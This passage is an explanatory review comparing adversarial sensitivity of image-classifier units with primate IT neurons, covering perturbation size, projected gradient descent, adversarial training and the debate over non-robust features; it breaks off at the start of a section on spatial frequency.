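# Vision-network units driven by imperceptible non-robust features, compared with the sensitivity of primate neurons

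## Network units, IT neurons and the size of an image perturbation

Image classifiers are programs that assign a label, such as "beagle" or "teapot", to a picture. The most successful kind, the artificial neural network, learns from a large collection of labelled photographs. Since 2013 researchers have known that a change too faint for people to notice can make such a network choose the wrong label. The same faint patterns can also greatly change the value of a single unit, one of the many numbers the network computes before it chooses a label. On one account these patterns are non-robust features, which are regularities in the training photographs that help predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can undo. Neuroscientists have begun to test whether small image changes also alter the responses of the neurons that monkeys and people use to recognise objects.

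Such a test needs a unit on one side, a neuron on the other, and a common measure of how small a change is.

### Units and layers

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters a network as a list of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The network transforms this list in a sequence of steps called layers. Most comparisons with the brain use convolutional networks, in which a layer applies small filters across its input. Each filter multiplies the values in a patch of the input by a fixed set of weights and adds up the products. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) list the other basic operations of a layer as thresholding, pooling (merging nearby values into one) and normalisation.

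A unit is one artificial neuron or one channel, which is a single filter's output across the image. Either way, it amounts to a function that takes an image and returns a number, its activation. The same image always gives the same number.

For each category, the last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the units in the layer before it, and the category with the highest sum becomes the label. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, call this penultimate layer the representation layer. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network often used in this research, the penultimate layer has 2,048 units, and each is the average of one channel over all positions in the image. A unit's value therefore depends on how strongly some pattern is present and hardly at all on where it appears.

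### IT cortex and what an electrode records

Inferior temporal cortex (IT) is the last stage of the ventral visual stream, the pathway in the primate brain that runs from area V1 through V2 and V4 and processes object identity. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) describes rapid recognition as a largely feedforward cascade that ends in IT. Neurons there tend to respond to particular complex combinations of features (Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto, 2025, *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe*).

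IT resembles a network's penultimate layer in that it holds information in a form that a weighted sum can turn into a decision. In *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) measured human accuracy on 64 recognition tests, some easy ("car or not") and some hard (one car model against others). They then recorded from IT and V4 in monkeys viewing the same images. Weighted sums of IT firing rates reproduced the human pattern of easy and hard tests, while sums based on pixels, simulated V1 responses or V4 recordings matched it poorly.

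Experimenters record from IT with implanted arrays of electrodes. For *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) used arrays of 96 electrodes, each 1.5 mm long and 0.4 mm from its neighbour. Software filters the voltage at each electrode and counts a spike, the brief electrical pulse of an active neuron, whenever the voltage dips by more than three standard deviations. The response to an image is the average spike rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appears.

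Usually this count mixes several neighbouring neurons, so "neural site" is a better name for what is measured than "neuron". Single neurons are harder to isolate. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) had 168 IT sites in two monkeys but could isolate only 40 single IT neurons by their strict criteria. The mixing matters particularly for small perturbations, because if one raises the firing of a neuron and lowers that of its neighbour, the site's count may barely change. Unlike a unit's activation, neural responses also vary from one showing of an image to the next, so Cadieu and colleagues averaged the responses at their sites over 47 showings of each image.

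### Encoding models

No unit in ResNet-50 is known to correspond to a given electrode, so an encoding model fits a linear map from the network's units to each recording site. Yamins and colleagues recorded the responses of 168 IT sites to 5,760 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. For each site, they used regression on some of the images to find the weighted sum of network units that best matched the recorded responses. They called the result a "synthetic neuron" and tested it on images not used in the regression. The top layer of their network accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, which is the variation between images that remains after correcting for noise between showings. Cadieu and colleagues got better predictions from the 4,096 penultimate units of two other networks, though no network explained all of this variance. The method has changed little since, and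 *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) applies it to 162 networks and 298 IT recording channels, with responses to 22,248 photographs.

A good prediction score is weaker evidence than it sounds that a network's units resemble neurons, because a weighted sum of many units is flexible. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) points out that two networks can predict a neuron equally well on every image, one through a single matching unit and the other through a blend of all its units. When the number of units in the blend was restricted, a random network came closer to a trained one at predicting V1 neurons only once it had hundreds of units. A regression on ordinary photographs also fits only the responses to those photographs. It does not determine how the response changes when one of them is slightly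 perturbed, so two models with the same predictions for every photograph in the set may differ in their predictions for perturbed versions.

Encoding models also show that IT matches the penultimate layer only loosely. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* found that the best layer for V4 came earlier in the network than the best layer for IT, as expected, but the best IT layer was still a convolutional one, well before the classifier. Sörensen and colleagues likewise found that the layers they matched to IT were typically in the last third of a network but not at its end. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested small perturbations on IT directly, and they equate IT with the penultimate layer only "loosely". They built their own encoding model on an earlier layer of ResNet-50, which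 three criteria had favoured, and then compared the IT sites with penultimate units. Using the penultimate layer for that comparison is defensible because other tasks reuse it, but another layer could have been chosen.

### How large is a perturbation?

A perturbation, written δ, is a pattern that one adds to an image pixel by pixel. Like the image, it is a list of n = 150,528 numbers, some positive and some negative. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, its L2 norm is its length in the ordinary geometric sense:

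‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation size, ε, is the greatest length allowed, measured in the L2 norm by default.

Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and ε is easier to picture in these grey levels. A perturbation of length ε spread evenly over all n values changes each by ε/√n. Here √n is about 388, so ε = 1 changes each value by 1/388 of the full range, or about 0.7 of a grey level, and ε = 3 changes each by about 2 levels. By comparison, turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, which gives a length of √3, or about 1.73, and is therefore a larger perturbation than ε = 1.

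| L2 size ε | Change per value if spread evenly (grey levels out of 255) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | Less than one step of an image file |
| 1.73 | 1.1 | One pixel turned from black to white |
| 3 | 2.0 | A common limit in training robust ImageNet networks |
| 10 | 6.6 | Top of the range that Guo and colleagues mainly studied in IT |
| 48.7 | 32 | Every value changed by an L-infinity limit of 32/255 |

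The length in the last row is an upper bound. An L-infinity limit of 32/255 lets every value move by up to 32 levels, and if all of them move that far, the length is 388 × 32/255 = 48.7. Guo and colleagues give this figure for an earlier experiment on human viewers. A perturbation under the same limit is shorter if any values move less.

The meaning of a given ε also depends on image size. Images in CIFAR-10, a popular set of photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so √n is only about 55. At that size, a perturbation of ε = 0.5 changes each value by as much, on average, as one of ε = 3.5 at 224 by 224. Neither norm measures visibility, since two patterns of equal length can differ a good deal in how easily people see them.

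### Projected gradient descent

Most perturbations of a given size barely change a unit's output. For a unit that computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights w, the perturbation of length ε that changes the output most points along w and changes it by ε‖w‖₂. A random perturbation of the same length typically changes it by about 1/388 of that. Guo and colleagues likewise point out that an experimenter who samples random directions will probably miss the ones a neuron is sensitive to and conclude that the neuron is stable.

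An adversarial perturbation is computed to change a chosen response as much as possible within a size limit. The standard way to find one is projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as a general-purpose method. It raises a unit's activation on an image x as follows.

1. Start from a random perturbation no longer than ε.
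2. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the image, that is, how fast the activation would rise with each of the 150,528 values.
3. Take a step in that direction. Under an L2 limit the step follows the gradient and has a fixed length. Under an L-infinity limit every value moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project back. If the perturbation is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε (under L-infinity, cut each value off at ±ε), and keep the pixels between black and white.
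5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation stops rising, then start again elsewhere and keep the best result.

To fool a classifier, one climbs the loss, the measure of how wrong the network's answer is, in place of a unit's activation.

The method is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because the surface it climbs has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starts for each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, although the peaks lay far apart, at nearly right angles to one another as seen from the image. An isolated higher peak could still exist, but gradient methods seem unlikely to find it. For each single unit, Guo and colleagues made 100 runs with 250 steps per phase. They tried raising and lowering the activation separately, and began each search with twice the allowed perturbation size before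 tightening the limit.

### Full knowledge and transfer

Step 2 requires the network's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has these weights and so has full knowledge of the system. An attacker without them can compute the perturbation on a different system and hope that it also works on the target. Transfer is the effect of a perturbation on a system other than the one it was computed for.

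A network can look much more robust to perturbations computed on another network than to those computed on the network itself. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist perturbations, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Projected gradient descent on the network itself, with an L-infinity limit of 8 grey levels, cut this to 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. Seven-step perturbations from an independently trained copy cut it to 64.2%. When they came from a copy trained only on unaltered images, accuracy was 86.0%, which on its own would suggest that the network was nearly immune.

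No one can compute a gradient through a monkey's visual system, so every adversarial test on a brain is weaker than a test that uses a network's own gradient. Guo and colleagues computed their perturbations on an encoding model of the IT sites and then showed the images to the monkey. A strong response shows that a site is sensitive, but a weak one could mean either that the site is stable or that the model gave the wrong direction for the perturbation. The measured sensitivity of a neural site is therefore a lower bound, and probably a looser one than the figure for a network unit.

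### Adversarial training

A standard network learns from unaltered or ordinarily augmented images, such as crops and mirror images. A robust network learns from adversarial perturbations of its own training images, a procedure called adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues write it as one problem inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

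Here θ denotes the network's weights, x a training image, y its label and L the loss. The inner problem is to find the perturbation of x that most increases the loss under the current weights, which projected gradient descent solves approximately. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image, which keeps its original label. Training alternates between the two and searches for a new perturbation each time an image is used, because one that worked on the old weights may not work on the new ones.

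Adversarial training needs a strong inner search for perturbations. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a single large gradient step, networks became robust to the narrow set of perturbations that one step produces but stayed vulnerable to the multi-step search. The network must also be large enough. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label under strong adversarial training. Even large networks lost some accuracy on unperturbed images. The wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with standard training, but its robust version reached 87.3%.

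This kind of robustness is relative to the ε used in training. Springer and colleagues treat ε as an adjustable parameter, which is zero for the standard network. The training objective concerns only the loss, so how much training stabilizes any single unit inside the network has to be measured.

### Comparing a unit with a neuron

A unit's activation has an arbitrary scale and a neural site fires in spikes per second, so the raw changes are not comparable. Guo and colleagues divide each by the response's own spread. For a response r, they take the largest change found within the allowed size, average it over images, and divide by σ, the standard deviation of r over many clean images:

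normalised sensitivity at ε = average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r(x + δ) − r(x)| ] / σ

A value of 1 means that the perturbation changes the response by about as much as the response typically differs from its mean across photographs.

A unit and a neuron may differ in normalised sensitivity, and also in which perturbations produce it. Suppose that each were a weighted sum of the pixels, with the same spread of responses over photographs and orthogonal weight vectors of equal length. Their normalised sensitivities would be identical at every ε, but the perturbation that changed the unit's response most would not change the neuron's response at all.

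## Non-robust features: definition, evidence and criticism

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that non-robust features make networks vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Networks learn these features, they argued, because training for accuracy rewards the use of any regularity that predicts the label. Much of the early research had treated the perturbations as a malfunction caused by the large number of values in an image or by chance patterns in a finite training set. Critics of the non-robust features explanation have since disputed how much of the vulnerability it accounts for, and whether the regularities are related to visible objects.

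### Definitions and a numerical example

The definitions concern a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. A unit in a network is a feature, and so is an abstract quantity such as how furry the pictured thing is. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the images, and then define three properties:

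- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ. That is, it correlates with the label.
- A feature is γ-robustly useful if the average over (x, y) of [ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] is at least γ. It still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change to every image.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

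In this scheme, a classifier computes a weighted sum of features and predicts the label from the sign of that sum. Standard training uses any useful feature to lower the loss, whether or not it is robust.

The robust usefulness of a linear feature is easy to calculate. Goh showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) that it equals the feature's ordinary usefulness minus ε times the most that one unit of perturbation can change the feature's value.

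Suppose an image consists of only two values, A and B. A averages +3 in one class and −3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 4 within each class. B averages +0.4 and −0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each class. Over both classes together, the standard deviations are 5 and 0.5, so the scaled features are A/5 and B/0.5.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 |
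| Change per unit of perturbation | 0.2 | 2 |
| Robust usefulness at ε = 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 |
| Accuracy with this feature alone (normal variation) | 77% | 91% |
| The same at ε = 0.5 | 73% | 37% |

Feature B predicts the label better, but a perturbation of size ε = 0.5 is enough to make it negatively correlated with the label. The best weighted sum of the two features is 94% accurate, but it weights B heavily, so its accuracy drops to 53% at ε = 0.5. Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on ε, since B would count as robust at any ε below 0.4.

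### The data's geometry and the human idea of a small change

The example is a case of a model that Ilyas and colleagues analysed mathematically. The images of the two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance Σ, which describes how much the images vary in each direction. The maximum-likelihood rule assigns the label

sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ)

If the values vary independently, the weight of each is its mean divided by its variance: 3/16 ≈ 0.19 for A and 0.4/0.09 ≈ 4.4 for B. The rule in effect measures distance in units of the data's spread, whereas the L2 norm treats all directions equally. A change of 0.5 is 0.125 standard deviations of the random variation in A, but 1.7 in B.

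In this model adversarial vulnerability is exactly the mismatch between the two ways of measuring distance. If an adversary pays a penalty C for the length of the perturbation, the extra loss it can cause in an image of d values is

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

For a given total variance, the extra loss is smallest when all directions vary equally. In the example, with C = 20, the formula gives an extra loss of about 4.07, nearly all of it from B. Splitting the same total variance evenly between A and B would reduce the extra loss to about 0.025.

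Adversarial training blends the two measures. It leaves the means alone but replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

where λ gets smaller as ε grows. Taking 1/λ = 0.5 for illustration, the variance attributed to A rises only from 16 to 17, while that attributed to B rises from 0.09 to 0.76. The resulting classifier treats B as much noisier than it is. Its accuracy on unaltered images falls from 94% to 85%, but its accuracy at ε = 0.5 rises from 53% to 74%. Real robust networks make a similar trade.

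The blending also changes which perturbation affects the classifier most. In the example, the angle between the classifier's gradient and the line joining the class means shrinks from 80 to 64 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this is why the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

People chose the L2 norm to approximate what looks similar to them, so "non-robust" describes how the data relate to a human standard. A linear model with two normal distributions can only show that a mismatch between the data and that standard would be enough to cause vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues altered the training data to find out whether photographs contain features like B.

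### A training set without non-robust features

The experimenters used a robust network as a filter to build a "robustified" version of the CIFAR-10 training set, because no one can list the features in a photograph and delete the non-robust ones.

1. Train a robust network by adversarial training, here a ResNet-50 with ε = 0.5.
2. Take a training image x with label y, and pick a second training image at random as a starting point.
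3. Adjust the pixels of the starting image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until the network's penultimate units respond to it almost as they do to x.
4. Store the result with the label y, and repeat for every image in the set.
5. Train a new network on the stored images in the standard way.

The starting image has nothing to do with y, so whatever remains of it in the result should not help to predict the label. Only the features that the robust network uses should still be predictive. This assumes that matching the penultimate units leaves all other features of the starting image unchanged. The experimenters built a control set in the same way, but with a standard network instead of the robust one. They tested every network on the original test images.

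| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, on the robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, on the control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the changed data thus produced a partly robust network, which makes it hard to attribute the vulnerability to the training method or the architecture alone. The 48% accuracy was stable under stronger searches of up to 2,500 steps. The new network was still far less robust than the one used as a filter. Accuracy at ε = 0.25 was 62% on robustified test images, so part of this gap came from the difference between robustified and ordinary images.

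### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The more surprising experiment used the reverse strategy, a training set in which only the perturbations link an image to the right class.

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. Give each training image a target class. In the random-target set, draw it at random. In the permuted-label set, always take the next class in the list, so that every dog gets the target "frog".
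3. Use projected gradient descent to find a perturbation that makes the network assign the target class. On CIFAR-10 the limit was ε = 0.5, or about 2.3 grey levels per value if spread evenly.
4. Store the perturbed image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images, and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish. They set ε to 3 for Restricted ImageNet.

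| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Permuted-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, every label in the permuted-label set is wrong. For example, every picture labelled "frog" shows a dog. A network that learned the visible content would label each dog in the test set "frog" and score close to zero, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The trained network gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the next label in the list only 16.2% of the time, so it must have learned mainly from the perturbations. Since it recognised frogs in unaltered photographs, the patterns that led the first network to classify a dog as a frog must also occur in real pictures of frogs.

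Perturbations computed on a robust network did not have this effect. A network trained on a permuted-label set built with these perturbations scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

The experiment also suggests why perturbations transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same fragile regularities from the same kind of photographs, a perturbation that alters these regularities should affect both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a permuted-label set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this set.

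The online journal *Distill* invited comments on the work. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) records that two initially sceptical commentators reproduced the wrong-label result with their own code. A replication in 2026 found 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for permuted labels. The dispute has therefore been about how to interpret the result.

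### Leaked visible content and copied networks

A small perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly but cannot reverse it. Suppose a feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by 0.1. In a random-target set, half of the images labelled "cat" show cats, with the feature raised to 1.1, and half show dogs, with the feature raised to −0.9. The feature therefore averages +0.1 over images labelled "cat" and −0.1 over images labelled "dog". A network could learn what visibly distinguishes cats from dogs from this small difference between the averages.

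Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much such a trace could contribute. Using the random-target set, he trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust linear features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. He compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure matches the published result for Restricted ImageNet, while the published CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%. The true leakage may be larger, since a linear classifier is crude.

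With the permuted-label set, the same method gave 6.8%, which is below chance. If dogs were relabelled as cats, for example, every image labelled "cat" would show a dog, so the nudged feature would still strongly indicate the wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the permuted-label set partly to rule out leakage, and Goh agreed that non-robust features plausibly account for most of its result. The 43.7% from this set is therefore better evidence than the higher 63.3%.

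Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits. A second network, trained only on those pictures and labels, classified handwritten digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, so the second becomes an approximate copy of it.

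Engstrom and colleagues accepted that copying takes place but denied that it was a rival explanation. The experiment works when the two networks have different architectures, so the copying must transfer features, and a copied feature helps on new photographs only if it was already useful. Wallace's mislabelled images also differ from the permuted-label set. A horse on a green background that a network mistakes for a frog visibly shares something with frogs. In the permuted-label set, the target labels don't depend on what each picture looks like, so the perturbation is the only likely carrier of the information.

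### Objections to the definition

The formal definition includes features that the idea behind it would exclude. Goh mixed a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, and the definition counts the result as useful and non-robust. Suppose the example above had a third value that was pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If it were added to A in equal parts after scaling, the mixture would have a usefulness of 0.42, all of it due to A, but a tiny perturbation of the noise could swamp it. Goh also built a more convincing example by adding up many linear features, each fragile and nearly useless alone. Together they predicted the label well, which suggests what a real non-robust feature might be like.

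Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows contaminated mixtures of a useful feature and noise, but argue that their experiment rules them out. Perturbing such a mixture would change only the noise and leave the useful feature paired with the wrong label, so a network trained on the permuted-label set would fail on the test images.

Nakkiran (2019) makes a harsher criticism in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, arguing that the definition is vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct a function that has the same values on every image in the data but changes sharply when those images are altered slightly. Every dataset would then have non-robust features. This is a valid objection to the definition, but it doesn't affect the wrong-label experiment, because a function constructed this way would not help a new network recognise frogs. The experiment is a more demanding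 test than the definition because it requires that a network can learn a pattern from perturbations and then use it on ordinary photographs.

### Perturbations that exploit the flaws of one network

Some perturbations fail that test. Nakkiran changed the search so that each step raised the attacked network's confidence in the target class and ten other networks' confidence in the true class. The resulting perturbations fool only the attacked network. He then repeated the permuted-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of perturbation, under an L2 limit of 2.5.

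| | Ordinary search | Modified search |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations that fool the attacked network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Perturbations that give a new network the target label | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy on true labels after training on the perturbed set | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Accuracy on shifted labels after the same training | 27.3% | 70.8% |

A new network could learn nothing useful from the perturbations made by the modified search. Nakkiran calls these perturbations bugs, meaning quirks of one trained network that reflect no regularity in photographs. His results also qualify the claim that networks favour the faint patterns over visible content. With an ordinary search under an L-infinity limit of 8 grey levels, the new network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so visible content influenced it more than the faint patterns did.

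Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even on data that a simple rule can classify robustly. His images were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. Pixel values ran from −1 to +1, and a simple rule could separate the two classes even if every pixel shifted by 0.9. But a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image when the pixels shifted by 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

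Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never denied that bugs exist. They had claimed that removing every bug would not remove the vulnerability, because useful but fragile features would remain. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations supported their account of transfer, since networks could learn nothing from the ones that did not transfer.

Both kinds of perturbation exist, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each is in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They used four extra copies of the attacked network, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. They averaged the copies' outputs, once for the original image and once for the perturbed one, and divided the distance between the two averages by the typical distance between unaltered images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means the copies respond as if the image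 had changed class, and a score near 0 means the perturbation works only on the attacked network. The table gives the share of successful perturbations on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10.

| L-infinity limit (grey levels) | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | not reported | 24.5% |
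| 32 | not reported | 3.5% |

The smallest perturbations of a standard network mostly exploit flaws specific to that network, while larger ones mostly alter patterns that its copies also use. An L-infinity limit of 3 grey levels allows an L2 length of up to 0.65 on a CIFAR-10 image, which is close to the 0.5 used in the original wrong-label experiment. Many of the images in that experiment may therefore have contained little that another network could learn.

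Two further tests suggest that the score reflects a real difference. Crawford and colleagues first applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to the perturbed images. Ordinary perturbations kept their target label 95% of the time. Those made to fool only one network kept it 4% of the time, and in 86% of cases the network returned to the true label. The second test used sharpness-aware minimisation, a form of training that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly. With perturbations limited to 1 grey level, it cut the share of low-scoring perturbations from 64% to 28%. The average L2 size needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore seems to remove many of the bugs while leaving the non-robust features as fragile as before.

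The score counts whatever the copies share as a feature, but networks with the same architecture and training data could also share a flaw that corresponds to nothing useful in photographs. Crawford and colleagues themselves expect a continuum between the two kinds. Still, their result matters for any comparison with neurons, because a faint perturbation that changes a unit in one network may not change the corresponding unit even in a retrained copy of that network. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect it to affect a monkey's neurons.

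### Usefulness under other training objectives

All these experiments trained networks to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are of any use to networks trained in other ways. They considered three methods that need no labels:

- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image;
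- masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden patches;
- diffusion training, in which it removes noise.

They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by matching penultimate units, as in the robustified set and its control. They trained networks on each version with four methods, including supervised training and contrastive learning, and fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations. They then divided the classifier's test accuracy by that of a network trained with the same method on the original images. With contrastive learning, the ratio was 0.79 for the robust version and 0.43 for the non-robust version. The lowest ratios across all four methods were 0.79 and 0.31, respectively.

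Similarly, perturbations computed on a supervised ResNet-50 transferred well to supervised networks with other architectures, but poorly to a ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one objective, and that a real feature should be useful under all training objectives.

That is a stricter standard than the original one, which required only correlation with the label. A network that fills in missing patches never receives a label, so it can ignore patterns that are useful only for predicting labels without contradicting the original definition. The finding does narrow the claim, because the patterns are regularities in photographs but seem to matter mainly to networks that learn to classify their contents. Training without labels does not seem to remove fragility either. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust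 features from the three label-free methods, and these too were of little use under the other objectives.

They also cast doubt on the robustified set. Using AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, they found that a supervised network trained on such a set kept 18.9% accuracy at ε = 0.5, slightly less than the 21.9% first reported. Under an L-infinity limit of 4 grey levels, networks trained on another robustified set kept 3.5% accuracy with supervised training and 0.2% with contrastive learning. They conclude that fragile features in the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability.

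Crawford and colleagues explain the same weakness differently. With perturbations limited to 8 grey levels, their network trained on a robustified set was only 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for a robust network. If bugs were responsible, most of the successful perturbations should have scored near zero, but only about a tenth scored below 0.10. The network had evidently learned non-robust features from images that were meant to contain none. As a check, they used this network as the filter for a second robustified set, and the images closely resembled those made with a standard network. They infer that robust features contain non-robust ones as parts, which standard training can pick out.

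### Dataset artefacts or small parts of visible objects

If that inference is right, the faint patterns are less alien than they look. Springer and colleagues had already raised the possibility in 2021, when they distinguished three types of feature:

- Type A features are robust and respond to patterns that people can interpret, such as the shape of a dog.
- Type B features are non-robust and respond to small patterns that mean little by themselves but belong to a visible object, such as the texture of a dog's nose.
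- Type C features are non-robust and respond to artefacts of the dataset, which predict the label but have no connection with the visible object.

The wrong-label experiment cannot distinguish Type B from Type C, since either would help networks classify ordinary test images. Springer and colleagues therefore trained networks on the random-target and permuted-label versions of CIFAR-10 and tested them on robustified images. These images came from a series of filter networks, each trained with a different ε. If the tested networks had learned only artefacts, they should score about 10% on the robustified images, which is chance level.

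| Test images | Trained on random targets | Trained on permuted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| Filtered by a standard network (ε = 0) | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| Filtered by a network with ε = 1/256 | 35.1% | 15.8% |
| ε = 1/16 | 23.3% | 11.1% |
| ε = 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% |
| ε = 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| ε = 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% |

Networks trained on random targets scored between 21% and 39%, always above chance. The highest score, 38.8%, is weak evidence because it comes from images filtered by a standard network, and these images also keep non-robust features. When the filter was clearly robust, scores were between 21% and 23%.

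Even those scores might reflect the leakage that Goh measured, but the permuted labels control for this. A network trained on them has learned to attach the wrong name to visible content, so any leaked visible content should push its score below the 10% expected by chance. Scores of 11% to 14% must then come from non-robust features that respond to something in the visible object. The margin over chance is small, but it is a lower bound on the contribution of these features, because visible content lowered the score.

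On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the permuted-label networks did better, scoring 22% to 24% for the same range of filters, against a nominal chance level of 11%. This comparison with chance is harder to interpret because the nine classes combine very different numbers of the original ImageNet categories (118 for dogs and three for frogs). If the test images are as unevenly distributed, a tendency to answer "dog" could by itself raise the score.

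Later work found that robustified images still contain non-robust features, which also complicates the CIFAR-10 result. Some of the score may come from fragile patterns that the filter failed to remove, and these may not all belong to visible objects. The experiment is fair evidence that Type B features exist, but it does not show what share of non-robust features they make up.

Springer and colleagues also asked which features different networks have in common. A standard network scored 58% on images filtered by another standard network, but 84% when the filter was a very slightly robust network, with ε = 1/32. With more robust filters the score fell again, to 56% at ε = 1. Their explanation is that a visible object has many small parts that predict its label equally well, that each standard network learns a different selection of them, and that a little adversarial training favours the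 patterns most networks use. Similarly, perturbations meant to produce one particular wrong label hardly ever transferred from a standard network, but transferred far more often from a network trained with ε of about 1/16.

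## Spatial frequency, contrast and why the patterns are hard to see

People rarely notice perturbations of the sizes discussed so far. In photographs, patterns that are fine are often also invisible and non-robust, but for reasons that have little to do with the sharpness of human eyesight. A popular explanation treats these three properties as one. It holds that the perturbations consist of detail too fine for the eye, and that networks are fragile because they rely on such detail.

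### Cycles per image and cycles per degree

Any image is a sum of gratings, which are patterns of smoothly alternating light and dark stripes. The Fourier transform calculates the strength and position of each grating. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as the shading across a face, and high frequencies carry hair, sharp edges and fine texture.

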